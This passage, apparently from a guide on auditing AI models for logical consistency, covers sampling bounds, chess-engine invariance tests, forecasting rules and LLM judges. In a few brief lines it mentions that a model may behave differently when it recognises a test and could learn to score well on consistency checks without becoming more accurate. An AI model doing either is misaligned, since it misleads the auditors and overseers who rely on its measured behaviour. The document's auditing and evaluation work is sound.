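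An auditor who wants to draw a wider conclusion can draw batches of questions at random and treat each batch as one test. The sample-size formulas then apply to batches of that size and kind. In the election example, asking about eleven candidates at a time would give a violation rate of 100%, and asking about ten at a time would give 0%, so the definition of the audit population should include the batch size.

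Larger batches take longer to check. The linear program's running time grows moderately with the number of events and possible states, but the number of states can grow very fast. Thirty unrelated yes/no events have 2³⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion. Andrews suggests starting with a list of states and building the events from it, which limits the number of states but restricts the audit to questions about events built this way.

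*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) applies the same idea to answers in words. Salla and colleagues wrote 390 case files, such as a schedule or a set of access rules, with five to eight connected questions about each. For every question, a model says whether the file proves a statement, refutes it or leaves it open. A language model translates the answers into formal logic, and a program called a solver checks whether they can all be true together with the facts in the file. The paper reports how often the answers are consistent in this sense and, when they aren't, the average number of commitments that would have to change, which is the distance as a count.

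The share of consistent sets rose from 0.56 to 0.94 with a procedure that finds conflicting answers and asks the model to revise them. Accuracy on individual questions changed little, and the gain didn't come from leaving more questions open. These figures are rough because the test set was a tenth of the case files, or about 39. A mistake in the translation can also create a contradiction or hide one. Salla and colleagues point out that taking a majority vote on each question separately doesn't guarantee a consistent set. This is similar to the problem in an earlier section, where majority answers could form a cycle.

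A solver is a safer choice than a language model for checking consistency. *LogiConBench*, a benchmark submitted to ICLR 2026, gave 14 models between two and five statements, with a truth value for each, and asked whether the values contradicted each other. The best models answered correctly about 85% to 95% of the time, but the average across all 14 fell from 67% with two statements to 60% with five. When the task was to list every consistent set of truth values, GPT-5 gave the correct list in 34% of cases, and most of the other models did so in fewer than 1%. Newer models may well do better, but five statements have only 32 possible sets of truth values, and an ordinary program can check them all without error.

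## What a passed audit covers

Suppose a model passes 299 negation tests that an auditor drew at random from a list of questions about national statistics. The auditor can rule out a violation rate of 1% or more for that list, rule, and version of the model with its current settings. But the auditor has learned little about questions on medicine, whether the model's comparisons are transitive, or next month's version. The pass also means little if a model that answers at random would probably have passed.

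### The population

An upper bound can be extremely low and still cover only a narrow set of cases. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela, discussed earlier, on four rules. Its rating of a position shouldn't change when a player makes the only legal move, when a player makes the recommended move, when the players swap sides, or when a board with no pawns or castling is rotated or mirrored.

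For the first three rules, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 positions from a database of master-level games. They kept only middle-game positions, defined as those after move 15 with at least ten pieces left, several of them not pawns or kings. Pawnless positions with many pieces are rare in such games, so for the fourth rule they randomly generated 200,000 of them, with four pieces on each side. They compared each with seven rotated or mirrored versions and recorded the largest difference.

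The table shows how often the ratings differed by more than each amount, on Leela's scale from −1 to 1.

| Rule | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned or mirrored board | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

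Swapping the sides never changed the rating by more than 0.75. With no failures in 400,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/400,000, or about one position in 133,000.

That bound applies to middle-game positions from master-level games. It doesn't cover endgames or the strange positions that beginners get into. Fluri and colleagues list their filters but don't describe drawing positions at random, so the bound holds only if their selection was as good as random. If they took several positions from the same game, the sample contains less information than 400,000 independent tests would.

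On the artificial pawnless positions, differences above 0.75 occurred in about 0.02% of tests, more than 25 times the bound for swapped sides. The two tests use different rules as well as different positions, so the positions may not explain the whole gap. But anyone using Leela to study unusual positions would be wrong to rely on the bound for swapped sides.

### Random sampling and directed search

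The search program from the first section looked for pawnless boards on which Leela's ratings were inconsistent. It started with 1,000 random boards and scored each by how much Leela's rating changed when the program rotated the board 180 degrees. It then picked high-scoring boards, swapped pieces between pairs, and made small random changes, such as moving a piece to an empty square. It repeated this for up to 20 rounds, then started again with new boards, until it had tried 50,000. Fluri and colleagues ran the search three times and compared the results with those from 50,000 random boards.

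| Method | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Search, first run | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Search, second run | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | <0.01% |
| Search, third run | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

The first run found nine times as many differences above 0.75 as random sampling did, and the second run found one above 1.0, while random sampling found none. But random sampling found more differences above 0.05. This may be because the search checked only one rotation of each board, while the random method, as Fluri and colleagues describe it, took the largest difference among seven versions. Comparing seven versions gives a board more chances to show a small difference. If so, the search helped more than the table shows.

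The three runs also show why a search can't estimate a violation rate. They found about 100, 250 and 150 boards with differences above 0.5. Random samples from one population would hardly ever vary that much. At a true rate of 0.3%, a random sample of 50,000 boards would nearly always contain between 115 and 185 such boards. In a search, many boards descend from the same few ancestors, so one failure found by chance can lead to dozens of similar ones. The percentages would also change if the program ran for more rounds.

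In a second experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts from the facts of a legal case whether the European Convention on Human Rights was violated. They took 500 cases, had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact in each, and checked by hand that the meaning was the same. When they picked the fact at random, the classifier rarely changed its decision, and only where its original prediction was close to 50%. When they picked the fact that the classifier weighted most heavily, the classifier reversed half of its predictions of "no violation" and 7% of its predictions of "violation".

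They found that fact by looking at the classifier's final attention layer, which gives each fact a weight. An auditor with black-box access can't see these weights, but could remove the facts one at a time, using one extra query per fact, and see which removal changes the prediction most.

The results for randomly chosen facts and for the most important fact describe the same classifier and the same cases, and which result matters depends on how people will use the classifier. If a clerk rewrites a whole case file, the rewrite will include the most important fact, so the result for randomly chosen facts would be too reassuring. The rate for the most important fact is also a valid violation rate, for a population with one test per case. The legal experiment therefore shows that an auditor can choose facts deliberately and still estimate a violation rate for a defined population, by stating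 the rule for choosing the facts and then sampling cases at random.

This suggests a way to use both methods in one audit. The auditor first draws a random sample and calculates the bound, then searches for failures and lists them separately. If one kind of test seems to fail often in the search, the auditor can draw a new random sample of that kind.

For example, suppose a search suggests that a model often fails negation pairs that contain a double negative, which make up 2% of the population. The auditor draws 1,000 pairs from that 2% and finds 50 violations, then draws 1,000 from the other 98% and finds none. The estimated violation rate for the whole population is

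0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.1%.

A simple random sample of 2,000 pairs would have included only about 40 double negatives and about two violations, too few to show where the problem lies. But it would have given a tighter bound on the violation rate for the whole population. Two violations in 2,000 tests give an upper bound of about 0.3%, while the divided sample gives about 0.5% because only half of its tests cover the 98% of pairs without double negatives.

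A low bound offers little protection against someone who wants the model to fail, since they can keep reusing the same failing test. Fluri and colleagues also expect that failures in stronger models may become so rare that only a guided search can find them. For such a model, a random sample would still give a valid bound but probably no failures for the developer to study.

### Other rules

A model can do well on one rule and badly on another. In their 2023 forecasting experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo on 380 groups of questions about the future, covering four rules. Two of the rules, negation and paraphrase, came up in earlier sections. The third was that some forecasts can only move in one direction over time. For example, the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't be lower in 2040 than in 2036. The fourth was Bayes' rule, which links two events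 A and B:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule in 10.9% of tests, the rule about time in 16.0%, and Bayes' rule in 58.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable because each rule has its own measure of a violation. For Bayes' rule, the measure is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of 0.04 counts as strong, while the negation rule requires a gap of 0.2.

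Fluri and colleagues then tested whether the improvement from the first section's negation prompt, which has GPT-4 answer a question and its opposite together, carried over to other rules. They ran the test at two temperature settings, which control how much randomness goes into each answer.

| GPT-4 | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
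| Temperature 0, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| Temperature 0.5, original prompt | 8.6% | 14.4% | 74.5% |
| Temperature 0.5, negation prompt | 4.6% | 9.6% | 62.7% |

At temperature 0, the prompt cut negation failures by almost three quarters but didn't reduce paraphrase or Bayes failures. The researchers considered this a small piece of evidence that consistency under one rule doesn't spread to others. The evidence is very weak, because the increases in paraphrase failures (from 13 to 18 out of 104) and Bayes failures (from 30 to 35 out of 51) could easily be chance, and both kinds of failure fell at temperature 0.5.

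These models are long out of date, and prompting a model only approximates training it. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tried a different method on GPT-4o-mini. Before giving a forecast, their program asked the model a logically related question and adjusted the forecast so that the two answers fitted the rule. It could then repeat this with the adjusted forecasts. After four rounds with the negation rule, the share of negation pairs over the cut-off fell from 43% to 9%. But the failure rate on a rule about "A and B" rose from 20% to 65%. Under this rule, the probability of "A and B" can't be higher than that of either part, or lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1.

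The choice of rule seems to matter. Paleka and colleagues made four adjustments with the law of total probability, the rule that Potash tested, and the average size of violations fell for all ten of their rules. But the share of negation pairs over the cut-off rose from 43% to 53%, because there were more small violations and fewer large ones. They concluded that adjusting for one rule doesn't reliably improve the others.

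Training can also make a model more consistent on one rule and less consistent on another. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on about 54,000 forecasting questions, rewarding it for accuracy but not for consistency. They then checked its consistency with Paleka and colleagues' tests. The average violation fell by 75% for the "A and B" rule but rose by 46% for the negation rule. Across all the rules, it fell by 15%, so a combined score alone would not have shown the increase for the negation rule.

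In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a consistency rule. They studied language models that judge whether an AI's reply breaks any of 57 rules of conduct, which they adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. A reply that breaks one rule breaks the set, so a judge's verdict on the whole set should match its verdicts on the separate rules, but often it didn't. In one reply, an AI told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the whole set.

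Liao and colleagues rewarded another judge, Gemma-4-31B, for verdicts on the whole set that matched its earlier verdicts on the separate rules. On cases it hadn't seen in training, the share of inconsistent verdicts fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports a similar result for models that look up documents before they answer. Training them to answer consistently across paraphrases also made them more consistent on a dataset they hadn't trained on.

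In both results, improvements carried over to new cases under the same rule. To find out whether they also carry over to other rules, a researcher would have to train a model on one rule and measure its consistency under the others before and after. Until there is good evidence that they do, an auditor should treat consistency under each rule as a separate claim. This matters most if the developer knew which rules the audit would test and trained the model on them, because the model's results on those rules are then a poor guide to its results on the rest.

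### Tests that are hard to fail

Some tests are so easy that passing them means almost nothing. For example, suppose we test the shopping rule from an earlier section by giving a model £12 to spend on apples and bread in each of two weeks. An apple costs £1 and a loaf £2 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second.

The model breaks the rule only if it buys fewer than four apples in the first week and fewer than four loaves in the second. For example, it might buy two apples and five loaves in the first week, then five apples and two loaves in the second. The other basket would have cost only £9 each week, so the two choices suggest opposite preferences between the same two baskets.

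Suppose a shopper picks the number of apples at random in the first week, with every amount from 0 to 12 equally likely (including fractions), and spends the rest of the money on bread. The chance of buying fewer than four apples is 1/3. If the shopper picks the number of loaves the same way in the second week, the chance of breaking the rule is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. A shopper with no preferences therefore passes 89% of the time. A random shopper would have to face 26 separate tests of this kind before the chance of passing them all fell below 5%.

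A test can also be impossible to fail. If prices stay the same and only the budget grows, the model couldn't have afforded the second week's basket in the first week, so its choices can't conflict.

The economist Stephen Bronars suggested in 1987 that researchers compare their results with those of simulated shoppers who choose at random. The comparison is just as useful when the result is a score instead of a pass or fail. A common score, the critical cost efficiency index, is 1 if the choices satisfy the rule. Otherwise, it is the fraction to which the researcher would have to shrink the budgets to remove the conflict. The two baskets above get 0.75, because each costs 9/12 of the budget in the other week. In the two-week test, random shoppers would average 0.98.

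Andrews describes a 2023 study in which Yiting Chen and three co-authors gave GPT-3.5 budgeting tasks about risk, time, food and sharing money with others. The model's average score was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. A reader can't tell how impressive that is without knowing what random choices would score on the same tasks. Andrews accepts that the tests were demanding enough for the study's purposes, but points out that they involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. With more goods and budgets, a model has more chances to contradict itself.

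Uninformative answers are a useful comparison alongside random ones, because they can also pass, as an earlier section showed. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always says 50% satisfies the negation rule, the paraphrase rule and the law of total probability. This forecaster satisfies seven of their ten rules in all. The "A and B" rule, for instance, allows any probability from 0% to 50% when A and B are each at 50%. The forecaster fails the other three, including P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), where the left side is 25% and the right side is 50%.

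The chess rules have the same weakness. An engine that rated every position as a draw would pass all four tests but be useless for choosing moves. Likewise, a judge that marked every reply as breaking every rule would be perfectly consistent in Liao and colleagues' test. They checked for this after training and found that their model still gave all three verdicts (yes, no and unsure).

Before asking the model anything, an auditor can calculate how random and constant answers would score. Sometimes this shows that a different format would make a better test. For example, always answering yes or always answering no fails every negation pair, while always answering 50% passes every pair. The auditor could require informative forecasts, for example by also reporting how many pairs have a probability above 80% or below 20%, but a model may have good reason to be unsure.

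### Versions, prompts and settings

An audit tests a model together with its prompt and settings, and changing any of them can change the violation rate. Liao and colleagues tried three prompts on six judges. One asked only whether a reply broke any of the rules, one encouraged the judge to check the rules individually, and one required a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict. Requiring separate verdicts made three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, more consistent, but made Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5 less consistent. An auditor therefore can't assume a model will stay below its old bound when its prompt is replaced with one that seems more careful.

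The judges were also less consistent when the prompt contained more text. They were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules of conduct in the set, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of this may be reasonable, since a judge that reads one rule in light of the others, as lawyers do with the clauses of a law, hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But a bound from an audit with two rules would be badly wrong for a company that uses 57.

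An audit's result also depends on whether the questions share a conversation. When a judge gave its verdicts on the separate rules and the whole set in a single reply, the verdicts almost always agreed. The inconsistencies appeared when Liao and colleagues asked about each rule in a separate request, which they say is how developers typically use such judges in training.

According to Andrews, a 2025 study by Wen found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its budget choices substantially less consistent. A company that puts a role instruction in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) can't rely on an audit run without it.

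For a chess engine, the most important setting is how many positions it examines before it rates one. Fluri and colleagues varied this number while leaving Leela's network unchanged.

| Positions examined | Rating changes by more than 0.25 after the recommended move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 400 | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.06% |
| 3,200 | 0.03% |

Reducing the search to save computing time would make the engine less consistent, even though its name and network stayed the same.

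A replacement model that performs as well as the audited one may not be equally consistent. Fluri and colleagues tuned two versions of the chess engine Stockfish to play about as well as Leela, another engine. When they swapped the players' sides, the version that rates positions with a neural network changed its rating by more than 0.05 in 25.0% of positions. The version that uses hand-written rules did so in 16.4%.

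Updates are a particular problem because a company can change a model without changing its name. Fluri and colleagues tested dated versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, so readers know which models the results describe. Chandak and colleagues' training shows that an update can improve a model's forecasts but make it less consistent under the negation rule. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so the bound may not apply to its ordinary use.

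After an update, the auditor can test the old and new versions on the same new random sample. Suppose that, out of 1,000 negation pairs, both versions fail eight, only the old version fails two, and only the new version fails 12. The violation rates are 1.0% and 2.0%. Their separate 95% confidence intervals overlap, but the auditor can compare the versions using only the 14 pairs that exactly one of them failed, since the eight shared failures don't show which version is better. If the versions had the same violation rate, each of the 14 failures would be equally likely to come from either one, and the chance that 12 or more would come from the new version would be about 0.6%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the update made the model less consistent on this population, and the old bound no longer applies.

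## Whether consistent answers are more likely to be true

A model that always gives the opposite of the true answer passes every negation test. If A is true, it answers "no" to A and "yes" to not-A, which is consistent. Its answers about the three lakes are also transitive, because they form the true ranking in reverse.

A rule for "and" exposes this model. A consistent model accepts "A and B" exactly when it accepts both A and B.

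| A | B | A and B | Model on A | Model on B | Model on "A and B" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | no | no | no | passes |
| true | false | false | no | yes | yes | fails |
| false | true | false | yes | no | yes | fails |
| false | false | false | yes | yes | yes | passes |

The model fails whenever exactly one of the two statements, A and B, is true. If the auditor draws A and B independently from a list, the model fails half of the tests when half of the statements on the list are true, and none when all of them are true.

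A model can be wrong about every simple statement and still pass every consistency rule for "not", "and" and "or". Suppose it reverses its answers to simple statements and works out its answers to compound statements from those reversed answers. When A is true and B is false, it rejects A, accepts B and consistently rejects "A and B".

Any model that satisfies all of these rules describes a possible world. Its answers to the simple statements pick out one row of a truth table, and all its other answers are true in that row. With 20 unrelated statements, the table has 1,048,576 rows, and only one matches the actual world. Coherent probabilities can also be inaccurate. By de Finetti's theorem, they fit some probability distribution, but Andrews points out that the distribution could be arbitrary. For example, a forecaster could coherently give a 90% chance of rain every day in a desert.

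### What agreement leaves open

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) formalizes this limit for experts who sort items into a fixed set of labels. Two experts who disagree about any item can't both have a perfect score, but complete agreement rules out no evaluation of them, so they could both be wrong every time.

One example is a test of ten questions, each with the correct answer a or b. An evaluation of an expert consists of three numbers: how many questions have the correct answer a, how many of those the expert got right, and how many of the b questions the expert got right. Before anyone sees the expert's answers, there are 286 possible evaluations. If the expert answers a four times and b six times, only 35 remain, because zero to four of the expert's a answers and zero to six of the b answers could be right (5 × 7). But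 those 35 still include every total score from zero to ten.

Disagreement between two judges can reveal errors without anyone checking their answers. Suppose they disagree about 40 of 100 cases. They have made at least 40 errors between them, so at least one judge is wrong in 20 cases or more. A company that needs both to be right 90% of the time therefore knows that at least one falls short. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this kind of test a no-knowledge alarm and compares it to a smoke alarm, which doesn't identify the cause of the fire. The test can't detect mistakes that the judges share.

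The same limit applies to an auditor who puts two related questions to one model.

### When passing is evidence

Agreement can still make an answer more probable. For negation pairs, whether it does depends on the model's overall accuracy on the audit's questions. Every violating pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, so the answers in those pairs are 50% accurate. The answers in passing pairs must therefore be more accurate than the model's average if its overall accuracy is above 50%, and less accurate than average if it is below 50%, as it might be on questions about popular misconceptions.

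The size of the difference depends on whether errors tend to occur together. The table shows the accuracy of answers in passing pairs for a model that is equally accurate on statements and their negations.

| Accuracy on all questions | Passing pairs, if errors are independent | Passing pairs, if errors always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 60% | 69% | 60% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% |

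Suppose a model is 80% accurate, and a pair of answers passes the consistency test when both are right or both are wrong. If errors are independent, both answers are right in 64% of pairs and both are wrong in 4%, so both answers are right in 94% of the pairs that pass (64/68). If errors always occur together, every pair passes, and the auditor can't use the test to decide which answers to trust.

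Careless mistakes, such as overlooking the word "not", are likely to affect only one of the two answers, while a false claim that the model learned in training is likely to affect both. For example, a model that has learned that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will accept that statement and reject its negation.

### Inconsistency and error within one model

Potash could compare inconsistency with error because every question in the study had a known correct probability. For each of 130 comparisons, the gap is the distance between a model's direct estimate and the one implied by its other answers. Within each of the seven models, larger gaps were associated with larger errors in the direct estimate. The table gives the average errors in log-odds and the rank correlation between gap and error, which is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

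| Model | Rank correlation | Error when the gap is at most 0.1 | Error when the gap is above 0.5 | Gaps above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 |

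Part of this relationship is mechanical, as Potash notes, because a large gap between the two estimates guarantees a large error in at least one of them. The direct estimate's error also contributes to the gap, so the two quantities would be correlated even if nothing else connected them. If the two estimates had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the rank correlation would be about 0.37. All seven models have higher correlations, but the 95% intervals for Opus, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku include 0.37. The comparison is rough, since shared errors would lower the 0.37 and a mixture of easy and hard questions would raise it.

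The results for small gaps are more informative, because two estimates can match perfectly and both be badly wrong. But when the gap was at most 0.1, the direct estimates were off by only 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. The errors that the models' two estimates shared were therefore modest.

The link between consistency and truth may not hold for ordinary factual questions. Potash supplied the evidence in each prompt and used invented names so that the models couldn't answer from memory, which removed learned falsehoods, the errors most likely to be shared. Some of the measured error may also not reflect mistakes. When the evidence used a word such as "usually", the correct probability was based on a hidden number assigned to that word, so a model that interpreted the word differently would be counted wrong even if its answers were consistent.

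### Consistency and forecasting accuracy

Potash compared answers from the same model, whereas Paleka and colleagues (2024) compared different forecasters to see whether the more consistent ones were more accurate. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. For each forecaster, they calculated a Brier score and an average violation under each of their ten rules, then correlated the two across forecasters. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

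| Rule | Website questions | News questions | Does answering 50% to everything pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | no |
| Two conditional probabilities in a chain | 0.78 | 0.75 | no |
| "A or B" split into A and "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | no |
| Limits on "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 | yes |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | yes |
| "A and B" plus "A or B" | 0.20 | 0.02 | yes |
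| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | yes |
| Limits on "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 | yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | yes |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

On the news questions, the three rules with the highest correlations are the ones a forecaster can't pass by always answering 50%. This makes sense, because a test that uninformative answers can pass is a poor way to identify well-informed forecasters. The pattern is weaker on the website questions, and the correlations differ somewhat under Paleka and colleagues' other violation score.

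On the news questions, forecasters that did better on negation tended to be slightly less accurate, which is a reason not to rely on negation, the simplest rule.

Better models tend to be better at everything, which explains part of the correlation between consistency and forecasting accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and got 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The correlations with consistency were only slightly stronger. They left out forecasters that scored worse than someone who always answers 50%, because including them would have made the evidence look stronger than it was. They tested few models and say the trends may not hold for later ones.

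Later studies trained models on the outcomes of forecasts. The model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, which learned only from rewards for correct answers and well-judged probabilities, had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new questions. It also became more consistent overall, although its negation failures got worse, as the previous section described. The paper's main text reports a 44% overall fall in violations, but its appendix reports 15%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a method that improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 and reduced every kind of inconsistency it measured, in three separate runs.

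These results suggest that training a model to be right also tends to make it more consistent, but they don't show the reverse. When Paleka and colleagues used the adjustment program from the previous section to make forecasts more consistent, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

### Accurate but inconsistent

The v/k bound from an earlier section, where k is the number of answers in each test, limits how inconsistent an accurate model can be. A model that answers 95% of an audit's questions correctly can't fail more than 10% of its negation pairs. An accurate model can fail a much larger share of tests only if each test has many answers or if its accuracy was measured on different questions.

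A medical benchmark shows how a longer test can lower a model's overall consistency. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether the results of clinical trials might be biased. Human reviewers do this by answering 22 questions about a trial. An official chart turns the answers into a risk rating for each of five areas, and the overall rating follows the worst area. Huang and colleagues compared each model's own ratings with those the chart gives for the same model's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.9% at recognising which questions applied, and its ratings matched the chart in 58% to 99% of cases, depending on the area. But its end-to-end consistency was only 45%, close to the 47% obtained by multiplying the rates for the five areas.

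Differences in format can have a similar effect. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to rewrite multiple-choice questions so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then to answer the new versions. Many of the original questions came from benchmarks on which current models score near the maximum. The models averaged only 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

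### Consistent but wrong

That test was one of twelve in the study, published in June 2026. In each, a model produces something that should meet a specification, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judges whether it does. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 3,951 tests covering 491 concepts. For the medical concepts, they also measured how often each model repeated an AI model's mistakes that doctors had confirmed in a set of clinical cases.

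The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes. After adjusting for accuracy on a medical exam, a consistency score 0.2 higher was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the comparison included only ten models. Individual models were no more likely to repeat mistakes about the concepts on which they were most consistent.

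The way the study defines consistency may explain some of this. The study counts a failure if a model writes a flawed example and then correctly rejects it, and a success if the model approves it. A model that approves everything it reads would therefore do well on many of the tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency from real consistency. The link also weakened substantially without one test, which concerned correct answers with incomplete reasons. A model that approves incomplete reasoning may also leave out a safety warning when it advises a patient.

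The study shows that a consistency score can rank models in the wrong order. It doesn't show that consistency causes errors, because it is observational and uses only one set of mistakes. The ranking problem doesn't fully apply to negation tests, since a model that says yes to everything fails all of them, but these tests can't detect shared errors either. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Harsh Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions.

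### Should developers reward consistency?

One argument for rewarding consistency is that many important questions have no answer key, and consistency can be scored immediately, whereas a forecast for 2035 can't be marked until then. Another is that every violation contains an error, so a model that contradicts itself has room to improve. Andrews proposes penalising incoherent answers during training and cites as encouraging a 2026 study in which Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev trained a forecasting model on artificial data that obeyed the shopping rule from an earlier section. The model became substantially better at predicting what real consumers bought.

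One objection to treating consistency as evidence of truth is that a developer can remove a contradiction by changing either answer. Suppose a model fails 200 negation pairs, with one wrong answer in each, and training removes every violation by changing one answer per pair. If 80% of the changes correct the wrong answer, the other 40 pairs end up with two wrong answers each, and the number of errors falls from 200 to 80. If 50% are corrections, the number stays at 200, and if 30% are, it rises to 280. The violation rate is zero in all three cases, so the audit detects none of the remaining errors.

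Rewarding consistency helps only if it changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Potash's results suggest that this isn't guaranteed. The estimate implied by a model's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct estimate in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing the direct estimates with the implied ones would have reduced the average error for three of the seven models, and by at most 0.07.

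Paleka and colleagues suggest training for consistency as a possible next step, but warn that a model could learn to score well without becoming more accurate. They propose using a second model to look for checks that the first is likely to fail. Andrews also regards consistency penalties as an addition to other training signals, not as an objective on their own. LawZero's proposed system takes a stricter version of this approach. Its training penalises inconsistent probabilities, but the best possible score requires the probabilities that the evidence supports, so consistent falsehoods wouldn't earn it.

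An experiment could settle much of this dispute. A developer would train two copies of a model on the same data, reward only one for consistency, and test both on questions whose answers become known later. Supporters would expect the rewarded copy to be more accurate, including on topics and rules that the reward didn't cover. Critics would expect it to have fewer violations but the same or lower accuracy, and a larger share of pairs with two wrong answers. The result might differ between subjects, because the reward can only reinforce answers the model already tends to give. It would probably help where most errors are occasional mistakes and do harm where the model has learned a popular falsehood.

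### Ranking answers and models

A consistency score is most useful for deciding which of a model's answers to check first. In Potash's study, a reviewer with time to check 25 of Gemini's 130 direct estimates could have picked those with gaps above 0.5, whose average error was four times that of the estimates with the smallest gaps. The reviewer would still have to work out which estimate was wrong, and couldn't assume the remaining answers were right.

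Ranking different models by consistency is riskier. In Potash's study, ranking the seven models by average gap gave a similar order to ranking them by average error, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. But GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, even though Gemini's average error was 0.73 and GLM's was 0.41. In the study by Mancoridis and Hitzig, the ranking would have favored less accurate models. A ranking is more credible if every model answers the same questions, uninformative answers would fail the tests, and no developer has trained a model to do well on those tests.

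Auditors can check whether a consistency score is useful by testing the model on questions with known answers. Suppose a model answers 80% of such questions correctly. If it passes 680 of 1,000 negation pairs, its answers in those pairs are 94% accurate, as they would be if its errors were independent. If it passes 970, they are only about 81% accurate, barely better than its answers overall. The new questions should resemble the known ones in subject and difficulty, which is hardest to arrange for questions that nobody can answer yet.
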